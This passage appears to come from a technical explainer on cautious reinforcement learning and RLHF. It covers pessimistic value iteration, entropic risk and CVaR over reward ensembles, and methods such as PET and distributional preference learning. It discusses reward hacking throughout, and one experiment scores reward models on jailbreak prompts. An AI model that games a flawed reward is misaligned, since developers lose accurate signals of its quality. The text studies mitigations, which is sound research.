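The two probabilities in the last row mean different things. For pessimistic value iteration, if one collected the data many times in the same environment, the bound would hold in at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the repetitions. This guarantee needs no prior. The quantile's guarantee applies to the particular data set observed, but it relies on the prior and the model of the demonstrator.

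In the delivery robot example, the demonstrations never include rubber, so a penalty based on counts is at its maximum and, like maxmin, keeps the robot on the tile however improbable the harm. A reward posterior also depends on the prior, so even a fully cautious robot takes the shortcut across the rubber once harm is improbable enough.

Pessimism can also be used without recorded rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) infers the reward from people's choices, then runs pessimistic value iteration with a penalty that covers errors in both the reward and the dynamics. The policy loss shrinks as 1/√n, as in the standard results with recorded rewards, but the penalty is harder to design because errors in the learned reward carry over into planning.

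### When feedback can and cannot help

An adaptive agent applies Bayes' rule to every hypothesis M after each step:

new weight of M ∝ P_M(r, s′ | s, a) · old weight of M.

If the agent never sees the reward, only the factor P_M(s′ | s, a) remains in the weight update. In BROIL, all hypotheses share the same known transition probabilities, so the weights never change and an agent with memory has nothing to adapt to.

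Suppose the delivery robot will make 100 trips and the probability that rubber is harmful is 30%. A trip over tile returns −3.44, and a trip over rubber returns −1.9 if rubber is harmless or −10.9 if it is harmful. Without feedback, the mean return over rubber stays at −4.6 on every trip, so even a risk-neutral robot always takes the tile, for a total of −344. If the robot sees its reward, it can cross the rubber once and then keep to the better route, which raises the mean total to −238.

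A fairly cautious robot would also run this experiment. If rubber is harmful, the single crossing reduces the total reward over the 100 trips by 7.5. At α = 0.95, a robot that maximises the soft-robust objective tries the crossing for any λ above about 0.07. Without feedback, crossing the rubber lowers both the mean and the CVaR, so no value of λ justifies it.

Observations other than rewards can help if they depend on what the agent is uncertain about. Ni and colleagues consider agents that see no rewards after deployment and note that they can still improve when the dynamics are uncertain. For instance, the robot's wheels might drag after a crossing with a probability of 80% if rubber is harmful and 10% if it is not. If the wheels drag after one crossing, the probability of harm rises from 30% to 77%. If they run freely, it falls to 9%, below the 17% at which a risk-neutral robot starts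 to prefer the shortcut. If the robot cannot sense any effect of the damage, it has to ask its trainer.

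## Cautious training of language models on learned rewards

A language model writes by adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each action leads to a known state. When developers train it on people's preferences, the main unknown is the reward, as it was for the delivery robot.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score, to predict these choices. As in Bayesian REX, the predicted probability that someone prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. Finally, they train the policy π to maximise

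E[r(x, y)] − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the language model before this stage, and b is the regularisation strength. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give the solution: the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/b) and rescales.

The same exponential amplifies errors in the reward model. If an answer's score is too high by 3, its probability relative to other answers is about 20 times what it should be when b = 1, and about 400 times when b = 0.5. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, write that scores and quality usually rise together early in training, but then quality falls while the scores keep rising, and the answers become repetitive or overcautious. Researchers call this reward hacking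 or overoptimisation.

### One formula for several kinds of caution

A single reward model gives a score but no estimate of how reliable that score is. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, yet the models' scores for one short answer about who created Superman varied widely. With such an ensemble, or samples from a posterior, one can train the policy on the mean score, the minimum, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, or a lower quantile.

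Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the first three from one formula. Let p be the distribution of one answer's reward. An adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to lower the expected reward, but pays b times the KL divergence between them:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + b · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

Setting the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

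Q\*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/b) / C, with C = E_p[exp(−r/b)].

The adversary thus moves probability towards low rewards. Since log(Q\*/p) = −r/b − log C, the adversary's payment is −E_Q\*[r] − b log C. Adding the expected reward cancels the first term and leaves the effective reward

r̃ = −b log E_p[exp(−r/b)],

which takes the place of r in the training objective. This is the entropic risk measure with η = 1/b, so it is close to the mean when b is large and to the minimum when b is small. If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expectation is exp(−μ/b + s²/(2b²)), so r̃ = μ − s²/(2b), which is the mean with a variance penalty.

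Take two answers with normally distributed rewards and b = 1.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Effective reward | 5% quantile (α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Answer B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.375 | 0.68 |

A has the higher mean reward, but B has the higher effective reward and the higher quantile. If the original model gives the two answers equal probability, a policy trained on the means chooses A with probability 62%, and one trained on the effective rewards chooses B with probability 80%. A has the higher effective reward when b exceeds 3.75, and the higher quantile when α is below 0.63.

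The derivation does not require the adversary's b to equal the b in the training objective. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity and acknowledge that they serve different purposes. The choice matters because developers often use a small b. At b = 0.01, the variance coefficient is 50, and even answer B loses 12.5 points. Pessimism is also a choice. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper, which treats exp(r/b) as the probability that an answer is optimal, adds s²/(2b) instead of subtracting it.

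The normal approximation can penalize an answer too heavily when the reward models' scores fall into separate groups. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 3 and two score it 0. At b = 0.25, the exact formula gives 0.40, but the normal approximation gives −0.8, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because these have too few models to estimate the shape of a distribution. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71%.

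### A tail for each answer or for the whole policy

These rules take the tail of the reward separately for each answer. BROIL is less cautious because it first averages the policy's reward under each hypothesis and then takes the tail of those averages. Suppose a policy answers two prompts, and one reward model scores the answers 3 and −1 while another scores them −1 and 3. The minimum for each answer is −1, so the policy's pessimistic score is −1 under the per-answer rules. But its average reward is 1 under both models, so the minimum over hypotheses is 1. The per-answer score is lower because it combines the worst scores from different models, and neither model gives the policy an average that low.

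For the minimum, CVaR and the effective reward, the per-answer version is always at least as cautious as the version taken over the policy's average reward. As with tails taken at every step in offline RL, the gap between them is widest when the errors are independent and disappears when they are identical, and even a weak correlation narrows it. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 2 for each answer and α = 0.95, CVaR under a normal distribution lowers the policy's score by 4.1 when taken per answer. When taken over the policy's average reward, it lowers the score by 0.13 if the errors are independent and by 1.3 if their correlation is 0.1. The cautious agents of Mohammedalamen and colleagues showed the same gap, asking for help less often under one policy for all the clothing pictures.

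A developer who cares about average quality has little reason to use the per-answer version. It makes more sense where one answer can do serious harm, as in medical advice. It also discourages each exploitable answer individually, whereas a tail objective applied to the whole policy may allow a few of them if the rest of the policy does well under every hypothesis.

Per-answer caution also has the same shift problem as raw returns. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one reward model's scores for that prompt fits the data equally well. But it can change which answer has the higher minimum score across models. Subtracting each model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt cancels the constant.

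### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make that subtraction and do without an ensemble. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

[average score of the policy − average score of the reference policy] + c · (prediction loss on the human comparisons).

In each round, the policy samples several answers per prompt and keeps the one that the current reward model scores highest. PET then trains the reward model to score these answers lower relative to the reference answers, while the second term, the prediction loss, penalises it for contradicting the comparisons. This resembles Syed and Schapire's maxmin game, except that the adversary incurs a penalty for choosing an implausible reward function. Since the prediction loss is a negative log-likelihood, the penalty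 grows as the comparisons become less likely under that function. The caution applies to the policy's average score, as in BROIL.

The experiments trained Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, to summarise online posts, and a larger language model judged its summaries against human ones. When the policy used the PET reward model to pick the best of 64 samples, it won 39.2% of comparisons, against 32.0% with the ordinary reward model. With 128 samples the gap was smaller, at 36.8% against 34.2%. The table shows the results of full training with PPO.

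| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking. The pessimistic one did not, even though the policy trained on it moved ten times as far from the reference as it did with the penalty. This is strong evidence that PET removed exploitable errors. But its best result is only 0.6 points above the ordinary model's with a KL penalty, so on this task PET mainly removed the need for the penalty and improved the result only slightly. The gain was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 and the best alternative scored 95.0. The scores on that task come from the same model that labelled the training comparisons.

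### Penalties, quantiles and ensembles in recent tests

Banerjee and colleagues keep the KL penalty but multiply it by the variance of each answer's score, so that the policy can move further towards answers with reliable scores. In a simulated choice among three options, where the worst option had the noisiest score, ordinary training left the policy worse than its starting point in 39% of 1,000 runs, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware version. They then trained 80 language models with each method for several combinations of language model and reward model, and the variance-aware policies had more consistent true rewards. The rewards of a policy that moves less from its starting point will also vary less, so consistency alone is a weak measure of success.

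GRPO, a popular training algorithm, is another weak point. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long one full of buzzwords gets a spurious 20. The group's mean is 9, so training discourages the good answer (−0.15) and strongly encourages the bad one (+1.66). Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward, and they give an answer less weight when the distance between a high and a low quantile is large. The policy still maximises the median, so uncertainty reduces an answer's influence on training but doesn't lower its score. They report less reward hacking on three preference datasets. The guarantee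 that the intervals contain the true reward depends on new answers resembling the calibration data, and the resemblance weakens as training changes the policy.

A system that samples N answers and returns the best can use a lower quantile more directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, and proves that the expected loss compared with the best choice shrinks as 1/√n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score. Published tests on language models of CVaR over reward hypotheses are hard to find. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed rewards, where the exponential in their formula becomes unstable.

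More cautious ensemble rules have not clearly produced better answers. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared three ensemble rules with their own reward model. To build it, they copied parts of a network into eight "experts", trained these together on preferences, and averaged their weights into one ordinary-sized network. The table shows how often a judge preferred answers from a small language model trained on this merged reward model to answers from one trained on an ensemble of four.

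| Ensemble rule | Merged model wins | Ties | Merged model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

The plain mean performed best against the merged model, and the minimum performed worst. A second version of the merged model, trained with fewer experts active at a time, gave the same ranking and did worse than the mean. The merged model also scores answers as fast as a single reward model, while the ensemble takes four times as long.

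### Errors that all the models share

The main objection to ensembles, here as in offline RL, is that their members share mistakes, which no minimum, quantile or CVaR can correct. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because some errors appeared in every member.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an error shared by every reward model cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by 2, the scores are the same as they would be if the models were accurate and long answers really were better by 2. The models can therefore disagree very little and still share a large error.

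Partly correlated errors also limit how much averaging helps. If J models have errors with equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean error has the same variance as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. In one test of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56, and at that level, averaging any number of models would be equivalent to averaging at most 1.8 independent ones.

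They also compared ways of combining five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems. Choosing by the minimum score and choosing with an uncertainty penalty each gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using all five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The model writing the answers was weak, and only 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the test could easily miss a modest advantage for either cautious rule.

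One response is to make the ensemble members differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from reward models that used different random seeds in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than from models whose seeds differed only in the final stage. This takes a lot of computation, and models that learn from the same comparisons can still acquire the same bias. Fu and Xue's merging reduces the computing resources needed to run several models, but their experts start as copies of one network and train on the same data, so it offers no special protection against shared errors. Late in training, the quality of their policies still declined somewhat.

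Miao and colleagues penalise answers whose internal representation in the reward model lies far from those of the original language model's answers, since hacked answers tended to be outliers there. This penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, so it works even if all of them would overrate an answer, but it also discourages good answers of an unfamiliar kind. PET's adversary can search all the reward functions that its network can represent, so it may find one that fits the comparisons but scores an answer poorly, even if no ensemble member learned it. If the comparisons themselves favour long answers, though, a reward function that doesn't favour them will fit the data poorly, and PET will tend to reject it. Detecting that bias requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or raters who know about the problem.

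### Uncertainty about one reward and disagreement among people

So far the spread in rewards has represented ignorance about a single reward function. Rewards also vary because people disagree with each other, and more data won't remove that variation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) models this second kind of spread by predicting a distribution of scores for each answer. The distribution accounts for influences on the raters that are missing from the data, such as who they were or which instructions they followed.

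An ensemble trained on pooled comparisons can miss disagreement among raters. If half the raters love an answer and half hate it, every member may learn the same middling score, leaving no low scores in the ensemble's tail. Conversely, raters might agree about a new kind of answer that none of them has yet rated, and the uncertainty could then appear only in a posterior or an ensemble.

The experiment used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no labels to show the reward model which criterion each rater had used. The test prompts were jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores matched raters' choices on ordinary prompts.

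| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (normal), mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Distributional (normal), 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional (categorical), mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (categorical), 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model assigns probabilities to a list of possible scores, so it can represent a skewed or two-peaked distribution. Scoring answers by its 1% quantile (α = 0.99) instead of its mean cut the jailbreak rate by more than half without lowering accuracy. The quantile works because a harmful answer to a jailbreak is often helpful in the narrow sense, so it gets a high mean but a wide spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues only scored existing pairs of answers and trained no policy on the quantile, so the result doesn't show whether a policy could learn to exploit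 errors in the predicted distributions. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) compared the two kinds of spread on jailbreak prompts by testing the distributional method against Bayesian REX applied to the last layer of a Llama-2-7b preference model.

Using a low quantile over people protects whoever likes an answer least, so it is a decision about fairness as much as about risk. It also requires a reference point for each person's utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income families. Suppose showing the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of students and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. Showing it raises average utility by 3.2, but ordinary preference learning follows the majority and leaves it out. If missing the grant counts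 as a loss of 20 for the students it would help, the 5% quantile is −1 for showing the information and −20 for omitting it, so a cautious chatbot shows it. If omitting it counts as 0 for everyone, the quantiles are −1 and 0, and the cautious chatbot leaves it out. Each student would make the same choice under both reference points, so the comparisons cannot determine which one is right.
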